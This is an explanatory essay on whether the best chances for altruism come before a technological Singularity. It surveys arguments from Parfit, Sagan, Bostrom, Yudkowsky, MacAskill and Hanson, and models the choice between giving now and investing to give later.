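# Are the Greatest Opportunities for Altruism Concentrated Before the Singularity?

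## The claim, its assumptions and the terms needed to test it

The Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence rapidly transforms the world. Some writers hold that the best chances to help others come before it. They argue that until then, humanity faces threats that could end its history, and huge numbers of people suffer from problems that others could relieve. Afterwards, if all goes well, technology will have solved most of those problems, and people can attend more to how their own lives go. In *Higher Purpose* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky advised anyone who wanted to save a life or help a great many people to do it now. Earlier, the philosopher Derek Parfit had called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and the astronomer Carl Sagan had described a dangerous period that follows the invention of powerful technology.

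A flood shows the same pattern on a small scale. If a river will crest at midnight, an hour someone spends filling sandbags that evening may save the ground floor of a neighbour's house. An hour the next day would go to carrying out wet carpet, which a contractor could do just as well. Once the water has gone down, the helper can reasonably go home and have dinner with her own family.

Applied to the Singularity, the reasoning rests on four assumptions:

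- Existential risk, roughly the risk that humanity loses its future, falls after the transition.
- People alive now can reduce that risk.
- After the transition, little large-scale good remains for an altruist to do, or others will do it.
- One's own wellbeing then deserves a larger share of one's attention.

All four hold in the flood example, but small changes to the story can make them fail separately. If the river will rise two metres above any wall of sandbags, the neighbour is in great danger and the help is worthless. If the river floods every spring, the sandbags keep the house dry for only one year. A house that stays dry may still be cold, overcrowded and miserable to live in.

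### The main terms

A transition is a change that greatly alters the threats to humanity and the means of influencing the future. Most writers on this question have in mind the arrival of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The older name for this is the "singularity". MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009) describes it as a time of technological change so rapid that nobody can envision society beyond it, usually because machines can design machines more intelligent than themselves.

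Researchers now more often discuss an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems take over part of AI research, which has the same effect as making the research staff larger and faster. This added capacity produces better AI systems, which then add more capacity.

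Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists measure this balance by the returns to research effort, which exceed 1 when research labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If AI did all the research, those values held and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But bottlenecks may well appear, because experiments need computing power and a large training run can take three months or more. The same team judges that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that point. At the AI company Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from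 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

An intelligence explosion would give society less time to adapt and reduce human oversight of AI research, and it might let whoever controlled the most advanced systems escape the usual checks on power. The transition would therefore be dangerous in itself, even though it might also bring the period of danger to an end, so "before the Singularity" has to include the transition.

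An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*. A permanent worldwide tyranny could count as such a loss, even if everybody survived.

Longtermism explains why such risks dominate much of the debate. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define it roughly as the view that improving the distant future is among the main moral tasks of the present. Strong longtermism, according to Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, is the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now can still accept the advice to help early, because disease, poverty and ageing do the most harm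 before anyone has the technology to end them.

Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. In *What is lock-in*, Stafforini and Vandermerwe frame it as a prediction that some property of the world will very probably continue to hold for a very long time. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would make extreme lock-in feasible. They think institutions run by such AI could pursue a fixed set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

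The danger from a flood passes, but lock-in preserves whatever conditions exist when it happens. An altruist might have little to do after the transition either because nobody needs help any more or because people still need help and nobody can change their situation.

### The size of a threat and the power to reduce it

MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that if the risk of extinction were high but people could do nothing to lower it, the risk would be of historical interest but would have no bearing on what anyone ought to do. For example, Europeans in 1600 lived with the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, but they mostly did not know of these dangers and could not have done anything about them if they had.

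An altruist needs to know how much difference one more hour or one more donation would make. Suppose an engineered plague had a 10% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war had a 1% chance. Suppose also that a certain donation would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion if spent on preventing the plague, and by one in a million if spent on preventing nuclear war. The donation would do a thousand times more good against nuclear war, even though the plague would be ten times as likely to end humanity.

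Power also varies between people who live at the same time. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in rural Central African Republic, who lacks whatever opportunities a rich donor may have to protect the long-run future. His own measure, influentialness, is the expected good from spending a unit of resources directly at a given time, so the most influential time need not be the most dangerous one.

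A threat can even grow as people's ability to reduce it shrinks. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that machine-learning researchers have a good deal of influence now, because companies compete for them and they can refuse to work for irresponsible ones. They would lose most of that influence once AI had automated their jobs. If AI became more dangerous after that, they would be less able to reduce the threat when it was greatest.

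### What safety would leave open

If the danger passes, how much good remains to be done depends on how close humanity would come to the best future it could have. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* in 2025. The essay separates surviving, which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if humanity avoids them. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) models the expected value of the future as approximately the chance of survival multiplied by the quality of the future if humanity survives.

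MacAskill's illustration starts from an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise the expected value of the future by 2% of the best feasible value, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it by 72%. On these figures, improving the surviving future from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible value would do as much good as making survival certain.

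The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is close to MacAskill's own view but which many people would find gloomy. Someone who expected a surviving humanity to reach 90% of the best feasible value would get the opposite ranking, because certain survival would add 18% of that value and perfect quality only 8%. MacAskill also suspects that quality is harder to improve than survival, and he does not confidently rank it higher. Still, his example shows that ending existential risk would not by itself end opportunities to do good on a large scale.

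Perhaps others would do that good. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as the search for new drugs. If AI will soon find drug candidates far faster than chemists can, a chemist's search today helps patients who cannot wait for that AI, but adds almost nothing after it arrives. This supports the idea that people will have less to contribute later, but it also lowers the value of some early work.

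Work on other problems has to start before better help arrives. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advisers might not speed this up much. Agreements to share power have an even earlier deadline. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, so both have reason to sign a binding agreement while neither knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason. The assumption that others will take over the work therefore has to be tested separately for each problem.

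### Falling, constant and rising risk

The case for acting early also depends on how risk changes over the coming centuries. It is strongest if humanity is in a time of perils, a limited period of high existential risk followed by lasting low risk if humanity survives. Risk may rise until the transition, provided that it then falls and stays low. Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. His seven reasons include cheap detection and sterilisation that would stop biological threats, local production that could restart after a disruption, settlements in space, and AI systems that would block dangerous AI and enforce treaties. These are forecasts about technology that nobody has yet built at the necessary scale, and the ones about AI assume that its arrival goes well. If they are right,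 and people can lower the risk now, preventing a catastrophe today would make a very long future possible, which gives altruists strong reason to work on survival first.

Constant risk makes survival worth much less. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity could expect about four more centuries on average, compared with nearly a thousand centuries at 0.1%. Thorstad compares humanity to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for a weekend and a long, happy life follows, she should put a lot of effort into surviving. Halving Saturday's risk would raise her chance of reaching Monday from 64% to 72%. If the danger lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does on Saturday, so she does better to make her remaining days happy. If the risk to humanity stays constant, an altruist today still has reason to help now, but it may be better to help people in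 poverty than to try to prevent extinction.

Later technology will probably be more powerful than today's. Thorstad argues that anyone who thinks technology makes the present unusually dangerous therefore has reason to expect greater danger later, unless humanity learns to manage it. MacAskill notes that those later times might then be more important than the present. An altruist could respond by saving money for them or by founding institutions that last. This works only if humanity survives long enough to use what she leaves and people at that time can lower the risk. If they can't, she is left with the reasons for helping people alive today.

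### What it means for wellbeing to become more important

The assumption about one's own wellbeing is the vaguest of the four. It may mean only that a person's happiness would take up more of her attention after the transition because she had fewer chances to help others. Similarly, an evening with the family is worth the same after the flood as before, but the neighbours no longer need that time more. If large opportunities to help remained, she would lose this reason to focus more on her own happiness. Nor does this shift in attention lead to self-absorption. Yudkowsky expected altruists with nobody left to rescue to go on caring about friends and family, and about truth, art and freedom.

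A quite different view is that the value of a safe future consists of the wellbeing in it. Survival matters largely because of the lives it makes possible, so once survival is secure, the remaining question is how well those lives go. One's own wellbeing is a tiny part of everybody's, and promoting everybody's can require sacrifice. Suppose humanity is safe from extinction but has created billions of digital minds that can suffer and have no legal protection. Someone who could win them that protection would have a strong reason to give up much of her own comfort.

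People may also mean that morality will permit them to favour themselves more than it does now. Critics of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends wholly on its outcomes, often object that it demands too much personal sacrifice. A safer world would not automatically remove that demand. On a strict form of the view that Thorstad describes, people should spend their wealth on reducing existential risk when the risk is high and invest it for future generations when the risk is low, so they would owe a great deal either way. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, does not insist that people always do the most good regardless of the personal sacrifice, but a morality that permits this already lets people favour themselves to some extent before any transition. The claim therefore needs the further premise that the permission grows as other people's needs become less urgent.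 The flood example makes this premise plausible, since few would blame the helper for going home the next evening, but many would if she had left at eleven with the water at her neighbour's door. It is still a moral premise, which no forecast about existential risk could establish.

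## 1984 to 2009: A dangerous period, and the advice to help before it ends

### The dangerous centuries

Derek Parfit first claimed that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history in *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). He was introducing a puzzle about how our choices affect people who do not exist yet. He gave the claim as his reason for calling the part of moral theory that covers these effects the most important, but he did not argue for it.

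Parfit returned to the idea in 2011, in passages that MacAskill quotes, and wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". He argued that science and technology had changed the world faster over the previous two centuries than ever before, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could spread through the galaxy. He concluded that what matters most now is to avoid ending human history.

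Parfit explained his reasoning in a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. If so, only humanity could start a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, with lives much better than most people have today, but humanity could end before starting one. He doubted that nuclear war would end human history, but thought a very large asteroid could. In his view, the way to guard against many such dangers was to settle other planets, and the period would be less critical once people had spread out. MacAskill, who disputes the claim that we live at the hinge of history, found no other argument for it in Parfit's work.

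Settlements would protect humanity much as keeping copies in different cities protects a book from fire. Suppose each settlement had a 10% chance of being destroyed in a given century, and disasters struck each one independently. With three settlements, the chance of losing all three in the same century would be 0.1%. This protection works well against asteroids, since one that hits Earth misses Mars, but less well against a war or a hostile AI, which could travel to Mars on the same rockets as the settlers. Parfit knew that people were creating some of the risks themselves, and his argument is incomplete for those risks.

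Carl Sagan, who MacAskill believes influenced Parfit, had described a similar period in 1994 by imagining the history of other planets. In his story, intelligent life evolves, discovers the laws of nature, and gains the power to save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations survive what he called the time of perils by limiting what anyone may do with this power, while others perish. Sagan also wanted people to live in space as protection against catastrophes that nobody can foresee.

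Sagan pointed out that the same technology lets a species destroy itself and travel to other planets, and that both abilities had arrived within a few centuries. The chance that a random moment in Earth's 4.5 billion years would fall in those centuries is less than one in ten million. This figure only compares the length of the period with the age of the planet, so it shows how unusual the period is but is not evidence that the danger will end. Nobody has observed another civilisation that survived such a period.

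Parfit and Sagan measured the dangerous period in centuries. Few of their readers could expect to see the end of it, so they had little reason to discuss what a person should do with her own life afterwards. Parfit also thought that, in the meantime, the rich ought to give the world's poorest people at least a tenth of what they inherit or earn, because the poorest have much stronger moral claims to some of that wealth. The advice to help first and attend to your own life later makes sense only if the transition is near enough that a reader might live through it.

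### Speed and safety

If the future could be so large, reaching it quickly may seem urgent. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much would be lost through delay. Stars give off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives, and that energy is wasted until someone uses it.

Bostrom's estimate starts with about 10<sup>13</sup> stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs. Computers built around a star might carry out 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain carries out perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. The computers around each star could therefore run 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds, and those across the whole supercluster could run 10<sup>38</sup>. If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay prevents 10<sup>38</sup> people from ever existing, or roughly 10<sup>29</sup> a second. For readers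 who doubt that a computer could host a person, Bostrom also gives a figure for biological humans. With ten billion of them around each star, each second of delay still prevents more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, though the obvious lesson would be to develop technology as fast as possible. Suppose that the stars could support people for a billion years. A delay of ten million years would waste 1% of that time. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would add 1% of the full value, which would make up for the delay. Since galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom puts the break-even delay at more than ten million years. Nobody could hold technology back for nearly that long. A realistic delay of ten years would waste one part in a hundred million, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more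 than that.

This reasoning also works for non-utilitarians who value friendship, noble character or beauty, provided they do not care less about a person because she lives later or because many others are also happy. But Bostrom's ranking depends on a time of perils as much as Parfit's claim does. Humanity must remain safe for a very long time after it survives the present danger, and Bostrom does not argue for that in the paper. If the risk instead stayed at 20% a century, humanity would last about four centuries on average, and lowering the risk once by a percentage point would justify a delay of about four years instead of ten million.

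According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use the phrase to mean the value that would be lost if humanity died out, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost by delaying space colonization.

The ranking changes on what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now or who will exist whatever we do. Parfit's puzzle explains why this leaves out nearly everybody in the distant future. Who is born depends on when their parents conceive them, and any large change to society alters who meets whom and when. After a few generations, two different policies on new technology would lead to two different sets of people. Bostrom notes that such a policy therefore makes almost no future person better or worse off than she would otherwise have been, and on this view no one is harmed if the galaxies stay empty.

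Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. In 2003 it would have taken an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion people. Bostrom thought this comparable in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Depending on her skills, someone with a person-affecting view might therefore do more good by fighting malaria than by trying to prevent extinction.

On the person-affecting view, speed matters if people alive today might live to enjoy the results. Bostrom argued that nobody should put the chance of this below about 1%, given how often forecasts about technology have been wrong. A breakthrough against ageing might give people enormously long lives, but only if it came before they died. Bostrom held that a utilitarian who counts everyone who could ever live should always choose safety over speed. Someone with the person-affecting view must weigh the risk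 that a hurried technology kills everybody against the certainty that people will die of old age while they wait.

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) tried to put numbers on this choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

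The 97% comes mostly from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would allow a risk of no more than 33%. Even when the risk is below the limit, it may be better to wait while researchers make the technology safer. When Bostrom adds this possibility, the best delay is usually less than ten years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom warned in a note he posted with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best time all things considered also depends on other important factors.

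The model also implies that ordinary charity can be worth more before the transition. Someone who dies of an infection a year before a successful transition loses about 1,400 years of life, compared with 40 if no transition ever comes. Saving her is therefore worth 35 times as much. If the transition has only a 50% chance of going well, saving her is still worth more than 17 times as much. People who doubt that their donations could affect existential risk would still have an unusually good reason to help others before the transition.

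### Yudkowsky's advice to help now

In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) told readers who might live through the Singularity that they would never have a better chance to save the world than as humans on Earth before it happened. He added that they should do it for the world's sake. He thought the world mattered at least six billion times more than the warm feeling of having saved it, though he saw nothing wrong with enjoying the feeling too.

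He gave the fuller argument on 23 January 2009 in *Higher Purpose*, near the end of a series of essays on what would make a very good future enjoyable to live in. Most of the essay is about motives. Yudkowsky accepts that people with a purpose in life report being happier, but he presumes that they need only believe in their cause, so a useless one would cheer them up just as well. A woman who donates for that feeling has a reason not to look too closely at what her donations achieve. Yudkowsky contrasts her with a man who passes an elderly woman in the street, realises that a hundred thousand people die of old age every day, and sets out to do something about it. This man wants the deaths to stop, so he has every reason to find out whether his work helps.

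Such a person might wonder what he would do with himself if he succeeded. Yudkowsky's answer contains the case for acting early, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Most of today's highest-priority causes concern large groups of people in extreme danger.
2. A friendly superintelligence, meaning one that reliably acts for people's good, would fix every problem that it could fix and that is too urgent to leave to human effort.
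3. If all goes well, people will build one.
4. After that, nobody will need help as badly as many people do now.
5. Anyone who wants to save a life, or to help a great many people, should therefore do it now.

To support the claim about today's causes, Yudkowsky points out that ageing threatens the old, starvation threatens the poor, and existential risks threaten everyone. A cause ranks high when it affects many people severely, so neither one child who has fallen down a well nor a billion people with mild headaches would qualify. Few readers would dispute that the world still has widespread, severe problems.

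The claim that a friendly superintelligence would leave some problems for people to solve needs more explanation. In a December 2008 essay, Yudkowsky imagines a woman who has worked for twenty years on a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends along the way. An alien superintelligence then offers her a finished cure for thirty dollars. He argues that she should take it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs all the enjoyment she might get from finding the cure herself.

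The example supports Yudkowsky's view of which problems a friendly superintelligence should take over, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can build one, or that the one people build will be friendly. Some people expected nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, to remove almost all current problems. Yudkowsky agreed, but he expected it to create new dangers: unstable military balances, deranged digital copies of human minds, and AI produced by sheer computing power. Superintelligence could also create new dangers, and he avoids that objection only by specifying that it is friendly.

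The argument therefore depends heavily on the words "if all goes well", and he attaches no probability to them. If a hostile AI killed everyone, the chances to help would end too, and the advice to act early would be even more important. If superintelligence were still three centuries away, people alive now would have plenty of others to help and no deadline for doing so. And if the transition left half of humanity poor and powerless, they would need help as badly as the poor do today, so much of an altruist's work would remain to be done afterwards.

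The last step, from the end of extreme need to the advice to act now, depends on what a person wants. If a doctor on a malaria ward wants people to be well, she has no reason to regret a vaccine that leaves her with no one to treat. Her reason to work hard this year is that she has patients this year. The approaching end of malaria matters to her only because some help comes too late, as the vaccine would for a patient who dies a month before it arrives. Likewise, no help can reach humanity once it is extinct.

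The vaccine does close off a chance for someone who wants to be a person who has saved a life. Yudkowsky's advice to anyone who wants to have that memory later is "better get your licks in now". He admits that the motive is not the purest one, but recommends it because it is useful.

This is in tension with the opening of the essay, where he criticises people who help others in order to feel better. One reader, Consumatopia, replied that a motive with a selfish origin can still be real. A drug may cure a disease even though its maker profits when people believe it does. Similarly, someone may take up altruism for pleasure and come to care about the people she helps. That is a fair answer as long as the wish for pleasure stops guiding her choices. Pulling a child from a river makes a better memory than paying for a thousand mosquito nets, so a person who is collecting memories may choose the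 rescue even when the nets would save more lives.

Yudkowsky also assumes that help given now will work. He tells readers to learn how to be effective, but he does not show that an ordinary person can do much about ageing or extinction. The argument also leaves open when people should act before the transition. If the transition is ten years off, a donor can invest her money for five years, then give it away and still help in time.

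### What altruists would still care about

Yudkowsky thinks people would still have purpose after extreme need ended. They look at mass suffering today because it is the largest thing in sight, and they would see other things if it were gone. The real change would be that no solvable problem was so urgent that it didn't matter whether a person or a machine solved it. He calls this a major change but declines to describe it further because we do not live in that world yet.

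His essay of December 2008 helps to explain which activities would remain. In a race, it matters that the runner uses her own legs and that she could lose. If she could win at once by pressing a button, the win would not be worth having. Much of what people do for friends and family is more like the race than the search for a cancer cure. A woman whose father has just died may want her brother to sit with her, even if a machine could find better words. Truth, art and freedom, which Yudkowsky also mentions, can matter to people in the same way, though less obviously. A mathematician may enjoy finding a proof herself, but an engineer who needs the result for a bridge wants it soon, from any source.

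Some of these activities would survive only if powerful AI left room for them. Yudkowsky deliberately published *31 Laws of Fun*, his summary of the series, three days after the essay. He argues that people should be able to do interesting things with their own brains and bodies, and should not have to compete with vastly superior minds. Someone would have to keep those minds out of human activities or change human emotions so that people didn't mind being unnecessary. If an AI granted every wish before a friend could help, a person might love her friends as much as ever but never be able to do them a favour.

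Yudkowsky had worried about this in 2002. He wrote in *Singularity Fun Theory* that you can help someone you love only if she badly wants something she could not get without you. In a friendly universe, she might lack nothing. His example of help that could remain was a multiplayer computer game in which a man helps the woman he loves conquer a kingdom. This would count as serious help only if she wanted the kingdom so much that she would be unhappy without it, and a perfect world might not contain that unhappiness. Perhaps engineers could alter people's emotions so that giving someone a large benefit felt as satisfying as saving her from disaster. He thought a staged rescue of a character played by an AI might well be self-deception.

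He thought the problem could be solved but did not claim to have found the best solution. He also said he would not mind if altruism became increasingly rare, as long as everyone had the chance to perform at least one altruistic act. By 2009 he sounded more confident that people would find things outside themselves to care about. That confidence seems justified for love and curiosity but less so for altruism, because people who need nothing from one another can still share a meal or a joke but cannot rescue one another. Bostrom later wrote a book about the wider problem of purpose, *Deep Utopia* (2024).

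### What the first readers made of it

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had defined altruism too narrowly. Commenting on *Higher Purpose*, haig2 wrote that altruists can increase happiness as well as prevent suffering. If nobody suffered any more, they could still bring people novelty, creativity and joy. Missing out on some unimaginable degree of happiness might then count as suffering. The commenter pictured charities like the Make-a-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children, working at full capacity for repeat customers.

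This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that safety would leave an altruist with nothing to do. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because he claimed only that nobody would need help as badly as people do now. But it weakens the case that most of the good an altruist could ever do lies before the transition. The ten billion people Bostrom imagines around a single star outnumber everyone alive today. An altruist who made each of their lives slightly better might do more good than someone who relieves severe pain for a few thousand people now.

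At present, relieving pain usually does more good than adding pleasure. *31 Laws of Fun* notes that an unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than the most skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes. An hour spent getting morphine to a burns patient is therefore likely to do more good than an hour entertaining a healthy person. Yudkowsky suggests that a better world might correct the imbalance by ending unendurable pain and making pleasure more abundant. An hour adding to someone's happiness might then do far more good than it can now, as haig2 hoped. But it would still be hard for one person to do a great deal of good this way, since a superintelligence could probably entertain people as well as it could cure them.

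Another reader, Abigail, had a more modest hope. She enjoyed serving other people, and if nobody needed rescuing, she could entertain them. She did not have to sing better than everyone else; it would be enough to sing something simple fairly well and give one other person a moment's pleasure. A friend might prefer her song to a perfect recording because she was the one singing it. Her reply supports Yudkowsky's claim that purpose would continue, but it does not suggest that large opportunities would, because she looked forward to pleasing one listener at a time.

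Other readers thought altruism could disappear without much loss. One, vroman2, saw no problem with letting it become obsolete. Z. M. Davis quoted a story, "Border Guards", in which people who have ended misery admit that there will never be another Gandhi or Mandela. They count this as a kind of loss, but do not think a great leader should have wanted misery to last forever so that there could be more heroes. In a later discussion, *If you live as long as you want, what would you do*, one commenter said that he had never had a purpose in life and had helped people simply because he cared about them. If his brain became miserable once nobody depended on him, he would regard that as a fault and want it fixed.

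His reply distinguishes caring about others from needing to be needed by them, two things that the word "purpose" tends to blur. When a child leaves home, her parents may miss being useful, and may even feel lost for a year, but they would not want her to fail at her job so that she had to come back. If people felt such a loss after the transition, it would harm their own wellbeing, but the harm would be small compared with the deaths that the transition had prevented. Yudkowsky makes the same comparison when he weighs an altruist's sadness at having nobody left to save against the grief of a mother who watches her child die.

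Aleksei Riikonen made the most unusual proposal, which was to persuade clever egoists to collect "good guy points" instead of money. He reasoned that if civilisation did not destroy itself, people would spend billions of years in a happy world where almost nothing was scarce, so money would be worth little. Credit for having helped humanity when it was in danger would be the scarcest thing of all, because nobody would be able to earn any more of it. Historians would study the short period before utopia in every detail and draw up tables of who did what.

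This prediction depends on a lot of guesses. The egoist has to survive long enough to enjoy her reputation, and people have to keep caring about it for millions of years. They must also care more about old rescues than about whatever they come to admire later. They might love Abigail's singer more than a retired hero, for example. The proposal also rewards fame, which may go to the wrong people. A scientist who quietly prevents a laboratory accident may leave no record that anything would have gone wrong. Riikonen expected historians to be able to extract the memories of anyone who agreed, which would give them one way to find such cases. But the egoist's memories would also show that she acted for the sake of her reputation.

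Nick Tarleton thought that some egoists would not need the points. A selfish person who expected to live a very long time, and who cared about her distant future as much as about next week, already had a strong interest in a good transition because she would benefit from it. He suspected that most people find it unintuitive to benefit themselves by helping everyone.

We can use the numbers in Bostrom's model to estimate how much effort that interest would justify. If a successful transition gave an egoist 1,400 more years, raising its chance of success by one percentage point would be worth about 14 years of life to her. That would justify a great deal of effort, but hardly anyone can change the odds by a whole percentage point. Suppose that a year of her work would raise the chance of success by one in a billion. Her own expected gain would be about 44 seconds, far less than the year she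 spent, but the eight billion people alive today would together gain about 11,000 years in expectation.

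## 2010 to 2020: Whether to use resources now or save them

Yudkowsky told his readers to help before the Singularity, but they could still choose between giving at once and investing the money first. Several economists and philosophers examined this choice during the 2010s. They were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Most of them discussed charity in general, but their arguments also apply to someone who thinks the best opportunities will end at a transition such as the Singularity.

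### When waiting does more good

Let *R* be the factor by which an investment grows, *k* the good that each unit of resources does later relative to now, and *s* the chance that the resources survive and still serve their purpose. Waiting is better when *R* × *k* × *s* is greater than 1.

For example, a charity might treat a patient for $100 today but need $5,000 by the time the donor gives. Then *k* is 1/50. If the money is certain to survive, *s* is 1. An investment that grows tenfold gives 10 × 1/50 × 1 = 0.2, so waiting would do a fifth as much good as spending now, and the donor should spend now. If it grows a hundredfold, the result is 2, and she should wait.

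If the best opportunities come before the Singularity, *k* falls sharply afterwards. A donor who knew the date could still invest until shortly before it. Since she doesn't know it, she has to count an early Singularity among the ways her savings could become useless.

At 7% a year, money grows to about 5.4 times its original value in 25 years. If the cost of doing the same good rises by 4% a year, *k* is about 1/2.7, so *R* × *k* is about 2. Waiting 25 years therefore beats giving today only if there is at least an even chance that her savings will still be intact and useful. Someone who expects the transition within ten years should not wait that long.

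### Hanson's case for saving

In April 2013, the economist Robin Hanson advised donors at a talk in Berkeley to invest the money they meant to give and donate it shortly before they died. The blogger Scott Alexander described the talk in *Investment and Inefficient Charity* (2013). Hanson argued that invested money would grow faster than a gift made today, because a gift grows with the economy and investment returns had exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years.

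Hanson soon decided that his argument could rest on weaker assumptions. In *If More Now, Less Later*, he argued that saving does more good whenever interest rates are positive, as long as people will need help as badly in the future as they do now. For example, a seamstress who puts a dollar in the bank could have spent it on medicine or a sewing lesson, either of which might also have left her better off in ten years. Since she saves it anyway, she must expect the savings to help her future self more. A donor who wants to help her in ten years should then save on her behalf too. This reasoning does not cover people who save nothing and borrow all they can, who may include many of the very poor.

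Hanson accepted that donors should give now if worthy recipients were quickly running out, or if we lived in a time of unusual need or danger. People who expect a successful Singularity believe that recipients will run out, while those who fear a disastrous one believe we face unusual danger. His fellow speaker, Elie Hassenfeld of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought good opportunities were already disappearing for reasons unrelated to the Singularity. In the 1960s, childhood vaccination was the cheapest way to do good. By 2013, vaccines reached about 80% of children, and more money would not have gotten them to most of the rest.

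Alexander expected a singularity within about a century and tried to work out what it meant for Hanson's advice. He estimated that $10,000 given to Ethiopia would be worth about $150,000 to Ethiopians after 50 years, while the same sum invested at 7% would grow to about $300,000. Compared with giving, saving would lose about $60,000 on average if the world ended or stopped needing charity during those 50 years, and gain $150,000 otherwise. Saving was therefore better unless the chance of either event was above about 70%. Alexander had meant to reach the opposite conclusion, and he said the analysis had many problems.

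One problem is that money does more good while people are still poor. At the 5% growth he assumed, Ethiopia's economy would be more than eleven times larger after 50 years. He also left out his own earlier point that spending to influence the singularity might be an exceptionally good use of money and might soon become impossible. His 70% threshold applies to a donor choosing when to help Ethiopia, but not to one who could make the singularity safer.

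### Gifts that grow after the donor has given them

GiveWell's staff had another reason to give early, which was that the benefits of good deeds also compound. For example, a woman who recovers from an illness can go back to work and use her wages to keep her son in school. Wiblin (2015), in *An under-appreciated observation about giving now vs later*, estimated that such benefits grow by perhaps 20% in the first year, well above what most investors can earn.

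Christiano (2013), in *Giving now vs. later*, explained why this does not settle the question. The benefits of a gift cannot grow that fast for long. At 20% a year, a $1,000 gift would grow to exceed the world's present annual output within 150 years. As the benefits spread to more people, their growth slows to the rate of the whole economy.

Suppose one donor gives $1,000 now and another invests $1,000 at 5% for a year before giving it. If the benefits of each gift grow at 20% a year for five years and then at 3%, like the economy, the immediate gift will be worth about $3,880 twenty years from now and the delayed one about $3,950. Both gifts get five years of fast growth, so the only difference is that the delayed one has a year at 5% instead of a year at 3%.

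On these figures, a donor should hurry only if opportunities to start that fast growth are getting worse by more than about 2% a year. If her investments earned less than the economy's growth rate, she would lose by waiting even if the opportunities stayed the same. A transition could end the opportunities all at once, so Christiano's argument supports waiting only as long as the donor can still expect to give before the transition.

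### Trammell's patient philanthropist

The discussions of 2013 were mostly about waiting for years or decades. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, asked whether donors should wait for centuries. He argued that other people's impatience gives a patient donor a lasting advantage. In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he gave an example in which the cost of making a person better off by a given amount rises 4% each year, perhaps because people are getting richer. People also care about 2% less about their wellbeing next year than now, so they will postpone spending only for a return of about 6%. A donor who cares equally about both years earns that 6% while her costs rise by only 4%.

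Over a century at those rates, *R* is about 340 and *k* is about 1/50, so waiting does nearly seven times as much good as spending now if the money isn't lost. Land buyers show the same impatience. A 100-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so ownership that starts in a century costs only about 10% of that price.

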